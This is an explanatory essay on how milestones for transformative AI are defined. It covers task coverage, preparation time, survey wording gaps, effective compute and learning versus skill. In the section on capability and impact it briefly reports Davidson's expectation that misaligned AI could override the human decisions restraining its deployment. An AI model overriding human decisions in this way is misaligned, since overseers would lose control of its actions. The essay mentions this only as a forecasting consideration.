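# Why task-coverage definitions of transformative AI can misdate takeoff

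## Timelines, takeoff and the milestones that date them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters usually give either the probability that AI will reach the milestone by some date, or the year by which they think that probability reaches 50%. A takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will take to go from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. Governments, companies and safety researchers use timelines to judge how long they have to prepare, and takeoff forecasts to judge how long they would have to react once change is under way.

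A timeline needs one milestone, and a takeoff forecast needs a start and an end. The choice of milestones matters because the same people with the same evidence will give different forecasts for different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that 2027 will bring an AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team working without AI. They give only a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Forecast dates also depend on whether they allow for deliberate slowdowns. In its earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group settled that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its supplementary materials had implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters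 assumed none.

### Effects, tasks and learning

Three common ways to define a milestone are by AI's effect on the world, by the tasks it can perform, and by its ability to learn.

The term "transformative AI" was originally defined by AI's effect on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing background for a plan by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, to make AI risk a priority, and he wanted a term based on AI's potential impact rather than on how closely a machine resembles a human mind. A fairly narrow system could therefore qualify. One of his examples is AI that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up science as much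 as the Scientific Revolution did.

Karnofsky first defined transformative AI by the size of its effect, but nobody can confirm such an effect until it is well under way, and even then people can argue about the cause. He granted that this definition left a great deal to judgment, and he added a more detailed one with several alternative tests, one of which counts the jobs or wages whose tasks AI could take over. He thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the first too, though he noted that neither strictly implies the other. Many later forecasts use a similar task count instead of the effect itself.

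Task coverage is the share of a stated set of human tasks, usually weighted by economic value, that AI can perform to a stated standard. AI meets a task milestone when its coverage reaches a chosen threshold, such as 20% or 100%.

A learning milestone measures how quickly a system becomes competent at tasks it could not do before, and how much data and computing power it needs to do so. A system could reach this milestone on its first day of operation, when it still has hardly any skills.

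### Which interval "takeoff" names

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long it will take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on this question, lists his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

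Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures an earlier period than Bostrom does. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, so his takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. He treats the step from AGI to superintelligence separately, and his best guess is that it takes less than a year.

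Suppose AI could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, and became superintelligent in 2034. Takeoff would last three years by Davidson's definition (2030 to 2033) and one year by Bostrom's (2033 to 2034). Two people who predict different takeoff lengths may therefore expect the same events.

The speed of takeoff is also separate from its smoothness. People sometimes use "fast takeoff" to mean a sudden jump, perhaps from a single new insight, and "slow takeoff" to mean steady improvement. Davidson points out that steady improvement can be very steep, and he gives some probability to a takeoff that takes less than a year without any jump.

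### Capability and impact

Davidson's interval is the time between two levels of AI capability. His 20% milestone depends on what AI *could* readily automate, whether or not anyone has deployed it. He distinguishes this *capabilities takeoff* from an *impact takeoff*, the growth of AI's actual effect on some part of the world, which also depends on deployment.

The growth in AI's capability and its impact could differ in timing by years. If AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the aims people intend, Davidson weakly expects impact to lag. He guesses that the growth in capability will take about three years, and that businesses and institutions will take about ten to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. New technologies typically take decades to show up in economic growth. Workers and organisations that stand to lose will resist, and people will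 hesitate to hand over important decisions even when the evidence indicates that the system is safe.

However, impact could arrive very suddenly if a company kept its best models for its own research and then released superhuman ones all at once. Davidson also expects impact to outpace capability if AI is misaligned, since misaligned systems could at some point override the human decisions that had been holding them back.

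Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its impact, whereas task coverage usually measures capability. A forecaster who uses task coverage to date transformative AI is therefore making an assumption about deployment, even before considering any question about learning.

### How a present-day model learns

A large language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Developers track its progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration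 in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's models have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 on one such measure, taken on text from the company's own codebase.

The model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. This works best where a computer can check the results, which is a large part of why models are so strong at coding and mathematics.

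The developer then releases the model, normally with fixed weights that ordinary use does not change. Every user gets the same weights, but the context varies from one use to the next. The context is the instructions, documents, earlier messages and tool results available to the model while it works. Given the manual for an obscure machine, a model can often answer questions about that machine straight away, although nothing of the kind was in its training. But reading the manual does not change the weights, so the manual is not available in the next session unless it is supplied again. The software around a model can save notes and load them into later contexts, but how much this helps depends on how much a context can hold and how well the model uses it.

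To make a lasting change to the model itself, the developer has to either train the existing model further or train a new one from scratch. Wiblin describes both in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026. He thinks Anthropic built its Mythos model from scratch, with perhaps five times as many weights as its predecessor, and on the company's own capability index the result was about six months of progress in three months. Anthropic then kept improving the model for two months, and progress returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin expects AI companies to train a larger model from scratch every year or two.

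When people say that AI has "learned" to do something, they may mean that a model picked it up from its context in a few seconds, or that a company spent months and a lot of money training it into the weights. Human learning on the job isn't split this way. A new employee reads the manual, makes some mistakes and is better at the work the following week.

### Effective compute and the feedback loop

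More computing power in training generally gives a more capable model, and so do better algorithms, which get more out of the same computation. Forecasters combine the two in a single quantity:

effective compute = computing power used in training × efficiency of the algorithms

If a new method reaches the same capability with half the computation, efficiency has doubled, and a training run on the same chips for the same time has twice the effective compute. In 2023, Davidson cited estimates that the algorithms for a standard image-recognition test were doubling in efficiency every 10 months, a factor of about 2.3 a year, and that the computation a dollar buys was doubling every two and a half years, a factor of about 1.3 a year. Multiplying these factors gives roughly a threefold rise in effective compute each year on a constant budget.

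Effective compute depends on what counts as "the same level of capability", so it has no definition until someone chooses a test of capability, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges. The update adds that the idea of one number for training compute that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The tests in use are mostly collections of tasks, so an algorithm that made models much quicker to learn new work, but barely changed their scores on existing tasks, would hardly register as a gain in efficiency.

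Effective compute matters to takeoff because AI can help to increase it. AI systems write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. Better algorithms make better AI systems, which do more of the research. The idea that this loop could drive very rapid growth is what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Bostrom puts the underlying relation as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

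Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point at which most of the effort comes from the system itself, after which effort grows with the system's intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady pace. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

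The loop can also exist but be too weak to matter. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Wiblin describes a stronger version of the worry. An AI researcher told him that a year of doctoral work from a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet the field has needed gains like that just to keep its pace roughly constant. Chips for experiments could be another bottleneck, however many AI researchers a company can run. A better algorithm also has no effect until someone trains a model with it, so the AI Futures Project now includes retraining time in its simulations, which makes takeoff in them somewhat slower.

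There is now some direct evidence that the loop has started. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

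### Skill and learning out of step

It is an open question whether this loop depends on AI that learns as people do, and events in late 2025 make the question hard to ignore. Wiblin recalls that a common view in the industry that autumn was that AI would not do significant jobs until it became far more reliable, acquired continual learning (the ability to learn during use and retain what it learns), or underwent some other major design change. By December, programmers were handing substantial projects to AI agents, although as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning in the meantime. A forecaster counting tasks would have recorded a large advance over those months, while one waiting for continual learning would have recorded almost none. If skill and learning ability arrive at different times, it is unclear which should set the date.

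## Task coverage as a measure of AI progress

To date transformative AI by task coverage, a forecaster first needs a way to work out what the coverage is on a given day. Take a list of tasks and give each one a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%. Then:

C(t, p) = the total weight of the tasks that AI of date t could do as well as a professional, at a profit, after at most p of preparation

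Here p is the preparation time that the forecaster allows for training, engineering and workflow changes before judging the AI on a task. If p is zero, the result is snapshot coverage, C(t, 0), which counts only the tasks AI can do on date t without any preparation.

Suppose an economy consists of four tasks, and the AI of some date would need these amounts of preparation:

| Task | Weight | Preparation needed |
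|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | 30% | none |
| Bookkeeping | 25% | four months |
| Handling insurance claims | 20% | ten months |
| Planning laboratory experiments | 25% | no amount is enough |

Snapshot coverage is 30%. Three months of preparation leaves it at 30%, and a full year raises it to 75%. The same AI on the same day has therefore passed a 50% coverage milestone if the standard allows a year of preparation, but is well short of it if the standard allows three months.

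A longer allowance for preparation can add tasks but never remove them, so it either makes a milestone earlier or leaves its date unchanged. It could lengthen or shorten takeoff. If a year of preparation helps early systems a great deal and later ones only a little, the 20% milestone moves earlier by more than the 100% milestone does, and takeoff is longer.

### How published definitions differ

Published milestones rarely include a formula, but most can be described as a choice of tasks, weights, human standard, cost and preparation time. Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy uses shares of cognitive tasks. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025)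 has a milestone for fully automated coding and a later one for Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed "t-AGI", which compares AI with human experts given a time limit t for each task.

Expert surveys have added more definitions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey about "human-level machine intelligence". The newest of these definitions is that of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

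| Definition | Tasks | Human standard | Cost | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks, by 2020 value | a professional | profitable | one year |
| OpenAI's charter | most economically valuable work | "humans" | not stated | not stated |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | 95% of US remote jobs | top experts | a limit on computing power | three months, with a large tech company's resources |
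| t-AGI | most cognitive tasks | most experts, given time t | set aside | not stated |
| Grace and colleagues | every task | human workers | cheaper than people | not stated |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | over 90% of tasks in a US database | the median person paid to do the task in 2019 | not stated | not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | up to five times human labour | not stated |

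The lists differ a good deal over physical work. Davidson counts any part of a job that the brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. He would count a plumber working out what is wrong with a boiler and deciding what to do next, but not the purely physical labour. Grace and colleagues count every task, so excellent software with clumsy robots could score 100% on Davidson's list and fall well short on theirs.

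Ngo sorts tasks by how long they take people. In the term "t-AGI", t is the time a human expert is given for the task. A one-second AGI would beat most experts at recognising objects in a picture if they had one second to do it. A one-hour AGI would beat them at most of the tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI would beat them at supervising large projects or becoming proficient in a new field. Tasks with a longer t therefore include some learning, because people need weeks for it. The definition does not limit how long anyone may spend preparing the AI.

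### Weights and new tasks

*Forecasting AI Progress* takes its tasks from O\*NET, a database of American occupations, and gives each one equal weight. A chore that a few hundred people do each spring therefore counts as much as a task that takes up millions of working days. Weighting by economic value avoids this, but the forecaster has to choose a year for the weights.

Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. Fixing the weights helps because the share of the economy's income that goes to a task tends to fall once machines do it cheaply (the Baumol effect). If the weights were kept up to date, each task would count for less soon after AI took it over, and coverage could stall while AI kept improving.

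A fixed list of tasks goes out of date. Davidson grants that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones. Supervising a team of AI agents, for example, was hardly a job in 2020. AI could perform 100% of the tasks on the 2020 list while many people still earned a living from work not on it. A list that grows with the economy would avoid this problem, but what counts as 100% would then keep changing, and two forecasters could compare dates only if they also agreed on what new work people will find.

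### Standards, costs and copies

AI could beat the median bookkeeper long before it beats the best tenth. In chess, Go and draughts, AI took decades to pass through the range of human ability. Davidson thinks this range is much narrower among professionals than when amateurs are included. If so, it would matter less which professional AI is compared with.

It also matters whether strong results in some occupations can make up for weak ones in others. In a weighted sum, one small occupation that is hard to automate lowers the total by a fraction of a percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to reach 90% of the non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the same occupation could delay the milestone for years. The institute is more lenient on cost than Grace and colleagues. AI that did a job well at three times a worker's pay would meet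 its definition but fail their test.

Task coverage can come from one system or many. Davidson allows either one generally capable AI or many narrow ones working together, and thinks his model fits the narrow ones better. *Forecasting AI Progress* likewise describes machines doing the tasks "collectively". Enough specialised products could together reach either milestone, even if none could do another's work.

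Davidson also distinguishes AI that can *perform* a task, which requires only one running copy, from AI that can *automate* it, which requires enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it now. In his model, the distinction usually changes the length of takeoff by less than a year. The AI Futures Project also accounts for computing power, requiring that TED-AI be able to do any 10% of the remote jobs in question using half of the United States' AI computing power.

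### How much preparation to allow

Davidson defines his milestones by the tasks AI can "readily" perform. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. His measure is therefore close to C(t, one year).

The clause is there because a capable model with no access to a company's records, and no place in its procedures, may be useless there on the first day and valuable a few months later. Davidson cites 2018 research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that most occupations contain some tasks suited to machine learning, but few consist entirely of such tasks, and getting the benefit usually means redesigning the job. Snapshot coverage would miss most of that benefit. The clause doesn't specify whether a system's own learning during the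 year counts as part of the adjustment.

Preparation also takes money and skill, which a number of months does not capture. TED-AI gets only three months, but with the resources of a large technology company. It is hard to tell whether this is more or less generous than giving an ordinary insurer a year. A fuller version of the formula would need a budget as well as a deadline.

Most of the other definitions state no allowance, so each reader must supply one. The survey by Grace and colleagues stated one for 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year. The survey gave respondents no such guidance for the much larger question of when machines will outdo people at everything.

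### Every task or every occupation

The same survey is now the best-known demonstration of how much a milestone's wording can matter. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, paid those who took part, and randomly chose which questions each person would see. In October 2023 it received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

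Of these respondents, 1,714 forecast when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

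| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation is fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates, which people often quote as the survey's medians, are 69 years apart. This is very odd, because jobs consist largely of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which jobs would be left. The gap has been more than sixty years in all three published rounds, not only in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first round, reports a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

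Neither partial automation nor preparation time explains the gap in the survey. If AI could do nine of the ten tasks in every occupation, task coverage would be 90% and no occupation would be fully automatable, but both of the survey's milestones are at 100%. As for preparation time, the definition of full automation refers to machines that "could be built" for each occupation. This is if anything more generous than asking what machines can do, so it should have produced an earlier date.

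Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They point out that people in the occupations group first had to forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may therefore have had hard cases in mind. Only the tasks group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The word "task" may also suggest something short and self-contained, while "occupation" suggests years of experience and responsibility.

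The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations also appears in the raw survey answers, so averaging does not explain it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. The occupations group was sharply divided. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the chance of full automation near 0% and another put it near 100%. The date of 2116 is therefore an average of two opposing groups and reflects the view of few people in either.

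Adamczewski's preferred analysis pools the two questions and uses the median respondent instead of the average, which gives a 50% date of 2073. This choice has a large effect on the numbers, and he is quite unsure that the median is better. He also found that the tasks result has been reported far more widely than the occupations result, so most people who have heard of the survey have heard the earlier date.

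Even for the tasks question, the answer depended on the wording. When people had to give a year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, their answers implied a date 17 years away. When they had to give probabilities for set years, their answers implied one 34 years away. With this much sensitivity to wording, neither 2047 nor 2116 deserves much weight as a prediction. The gap between those two dates is good evidence that researchers do not have one settled date for full automation that they would give under any reasonable description of it. It is not evidence that jobs will take seven decades longer to automate than tasks. It also does not bear directly on learning, which neither definition mentions, though some respondents may have been thinking of what a person picks up over years in a job.

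Definitions can also change as others repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, relies on the 2023 survey and notes its framing gap, but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". That is much easier to achieve than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader of the review would attach the 2047 date to a milestone that the respondents did not forecast.

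### Newer forecasts

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, and in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures, from April and May 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists by the institute's definition. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050. These dates may also be later than the arrival of AGI itself, since most experts might take some time to agree that a system qualifies.

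There is good reason to suspect that these dates are too late. The same panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes at a stated success rate. For an 80% success rate, the median expert expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated it and that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it even more.

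The definition is often not the main source of disagreement. Lifland and colleagues forecast the automation of all white-collar work, a milestone at least as demanding as the institute's in most respects, yet their date is about two decades earlier. This disagreement is mainly about AI itself, and a better-worded definition would not remove it.

### Why forecasters use task coverage

For all these difficulties, task coverage has real advantages over the alternatives. It fits the models that economists already use for automation, in which production consists of many tasks and machines take them over from workers one by one. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks and at least matches the output of the people who did them. If those people move to the remaining tasks, the human effort on each of these rises by a factor of

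1 ÷ (1 − x)

At 20% coverage the factor is 1.25, and at 75% it is 4. Davidson treats this factor as the minimum boost to output, because abundant AI work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human work on others. A forecaster can therefore estimate growth from a level of coverage, which would be very hard to do from an intelligence test score.

Coverage can also be expressed in dollars. World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to human labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. This is partly why he starts takeoff at 20%, a threshold he calls fairly arbitrary. A 5% threshold could be met by a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which by the same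 arithmetic suggested coverage below 1%.

Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth instead, for instance as the time it takes growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Statisticians could measure that easily. But growth reflects AI's impact, and bottlenecks elsewhere could limit that impact long after AI had become enormously capable.

Another advantage of task coverage is that it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people. Someone who agrees with her can still ask whether AI could do the work of a claims handler. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. But their scheme does not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must do to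 count as general.

Davidson acknowledges other weaknesses. The model assumes that AI will do its tasks very cheaply, which may not hold for the first systems that can do them. It also treats tasks separately and adds up their weights, which cannot represent the possibility that AI may be able to take over one task only after taking over related ones. For example, if a claims handler spends the day moving between a phone, a database and a colleague's desk, automating the database work alone may save very little, while automating all three could remove the job.

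He also expects coverage to be hard to measure, and allowing for preparation makes it harder. A tester can at least try to observe snapshot coverage by giving today's AI a sample of tasks. To observe C(t, one year), someone would have to take the AI from a given date, spend a year adapting it to every task on the list, and ignore all the newer models released during that year. Companies have no reason to do this, so anyone who reports coverage with a year's preparation is estimating how a system would respond to adaptation that nobody has done.

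## Learning ability and how it differs from skill

The task coverage a system gains from a year of preparation depends partly on its learning ability. This is distinct from its skill, which is what it can already do.

### Drexler's argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that the standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning ability with skill. He begins with I. J. Good, who in 1966 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's definition and Bostrom's later definition of superintelligence both compare a machine's performance with that of human adults, but neither covers how the machine became so capable or whether it could learn anything else.

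In ordinary speech, "intelligent" has two meanings. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, although she can't yet do much, and an expert intelligent because he solves hard problems, whether or not he is still learning. People rarely need to separate these meanings, since nobody becomes an expert without learning.

Learning ability and skill can exist separately. If a drug or a neurological defect stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, but she went on solving difficult problems, we would still think her intelligent. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing it as fixed software. An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs rewards during training, but it can go on performing without them. In his 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described learning and competence as "dissociable components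 of intelligence".

The example of the scientist is a little weaker than it looks, because she has lost only the ability to retain anything new. She learned her science before the defect, and she can presumably still follow a new argument to its end, so she does learn things for a few minutes at a time.

Drexler was writing about control rather than forecasting. A system that stays the same while in use is easier to predict, and he wanted designers to see that they could have competence without continued learning. But his argument also matters for timelines, because if competence and learning ability can develop separately, AI may reach a given level of competence well before or well after it can learn as people do.

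Some definitions of AGI include the ability to learn. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, required such systems to be able to learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. It also describes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Task coverage is much closer to Nilsson's test than to Goertzel's definition.

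### Measuring performance across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. They considered whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and thought the answer depends on how soon someone has to manage a task. Someone needs experience to manage a hard task immediately, but may need very little intelligence to manage it eventually, since trying a vast number of solutions might work.

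Their formula, however, scores performance:

universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a test or a job. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Simple environments therefore count most, but the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.

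Learning affects the score because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. It has to find out by acting, and it may miss rewards while it does. Legg and Hutter give the example of an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how many rounds one counts, just as coverage depends on how much preparation one allows.

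This measure does not separate fast learning from knowledge the designers built in. An agent that starts with good guesses about its environment will score well even if it learns slowly. Nobody can compute K exactly, so real tests can only approximate the score.

### Measuring the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) tried to remove the effect of built-in knowledge from the measurement of intelligence. He argued that developers can get a system to any level of skill by giving it enough prior knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store an enormous number of video-game situations, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation by playing the move stored with the most similar one. With enough data it would play very well, but it would be of little use in situations unlike those it had stored.

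Chollet therefore divides a system's achievement by what it had to work with. In simplified form, its score on one task is:

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is its average score over a chosen range of tasks. Prior knowledge is the share of a solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information received during training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system must supply itself, because it is neither in the starting system nor in the simplest program that would have succeeded in training.

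Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. With value and skill set to 1, Chollet's measure divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. The first system needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has to see the same information many times before absorbing it, so its experience adds up to 2.3 and it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2. The first system scores five times as high, although a test of skill would show no difference between them.

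Chollet says his is not the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Forecasters don't need to settle this, but Chollet's formula poses a larger problem for them because it penalises prior knowledge, which is very useful in practice. A model trained on every accounting textbook may take over a company's bookkeeping sooner than a system that has a better learning method but starts with no knowledge.

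His formula also leaves out computing power and time. It measures only how efficiently a system uses information, though he mentions that efficiency in the other two could be measured as well. If examples are cheap and computers are fast, a system that needs a million examples could still be ready within a week. To date a milestone, a forecaster needs to know how long a real system, given what it has already learned, would take to become competent at new work, and how much that would cost.

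### Training for each task, or generalising

Developers can reach a given level of task coverage in more than one way. In 2020 Ngo contrasted a task-based approach, in which developers optimise a system separately for each task, with a generalisation-based approach, in which a system handles new tasks by drawing on its experience of different ones. His example of the second was GPT-2, an early language model trained only to predict the next word, which also did well on several other language tasks. He treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundary between tasks is often arbitrary.

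Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot where data is plentiful, as in driving, and perhaps to automate most tasks in medicine and law. But there are few chief executives to learn from, and each of their decisions depends on the company, its rivals, governments and much else. He thought systems that generalise would be running companies long before anyone could train a system directly for the job.

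Two systems can have equal task coverage even though one would need another training project to add the next task and the other only a short briefing. Today's language models combine very broad pretraining with reinforcement learning concentrated on chosen kinds of problem, so the effort needed to add a task can vary widely even within one model.

### Five things that "learning" can mean

The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists three places where a language model can hold knowledge: its weights, its context, and external memory such as files or a database. Common meanings of "learning" differ in which of these they use.

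| Meaning | Where the knowledge is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Using the context | the context | until the context is cleared |
| Retained learning on the job | external memory or the weights | across sessions, until something overwrites it |
| Learning from a few examples | the context or the weights | depends on which |
| Transfer from one task to another | usually the weights | as long as those weights are in use |
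| Retraining by the developer | the weights | until further training erodes it or a new model replaces this one |

A system that learns from a few examples needs little evidence, and one that transfers its learning can apply it to other tasks. Neither ability implies that the system will remember what it learned. A model may work out a company's filing codes from three labelled invoices and need to see the invoices again the next day.

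In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use persistence to distinguish learning during use from reasoning for longer. A model may give a better answer if it has time to search or try several solutions, but this usually leaves the model unchanged, so it must repeat the same work for the next user.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that save drafts and workspace state outside the context window so that they can resume a task after the context resets. The system in *Memento-Skills* (2026) goes further by building a store of skills from experience, which the model consults in later tasks. The system leaves the model's weights unchanged because updating them continually is resource-intensive and complex, but the model and its store together behave differently over time.

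It is disputed whether looking up saved notes counts as real learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that it does not. The paper cites research from 1981 which found that experts differ from novices in how they represent their knowledge, not just in how much they have stored. On this view, a model with notes on a thousand insurance claims is still a novice. The paper proposes keeping records of particular events in external memory and putting lasting general rules into the weights or another trainable part of the system.

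Task coverage depends on whether the agent handles its thousandth claim better than its first, and at what cost. If notes are enough to produce that improvement, it doesn't matter that the weights stayed the same. The comparison with human experts gives reason to suspect that notes will fall short in work that relies on years of accumulated judgement, but only tests on such work can show whether they do.

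Storing knowledge in the weights causes a different problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task can change weights that older tasks depend on, so the model gets worse at those tasks. Hou and colleagues explain that common remedies are to mix old examples into the new training data or to limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Some of the apparent loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it properly.

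### Who is doing the learning

The learner could be one running copy of a model, a fleet of copies that pool their experience, or a company's whole process for developing models. Suppose an insurer changes its rules on water damage in March. A single copy with fixed weights and no notes must be told the new rules in every session. If the insurer's copies share a file of corrections, they may all apply the new rules the next morning. If the developer collects corrections and retrains the model every three months, the new rules will be in the weights by June.

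Drexler's example of a fleet is self-driving cars. When he wrote, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and the company could use their combined experience to improve the software for all of them. With N cars on the road, collecting a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and the training cost per car falls to 1/N. If one car would meet a certain hazard once in a hundred years, 100,000 cars would meet it about a thousand times a year. The company can also test each update before release, which would be hard if every car learned separately.

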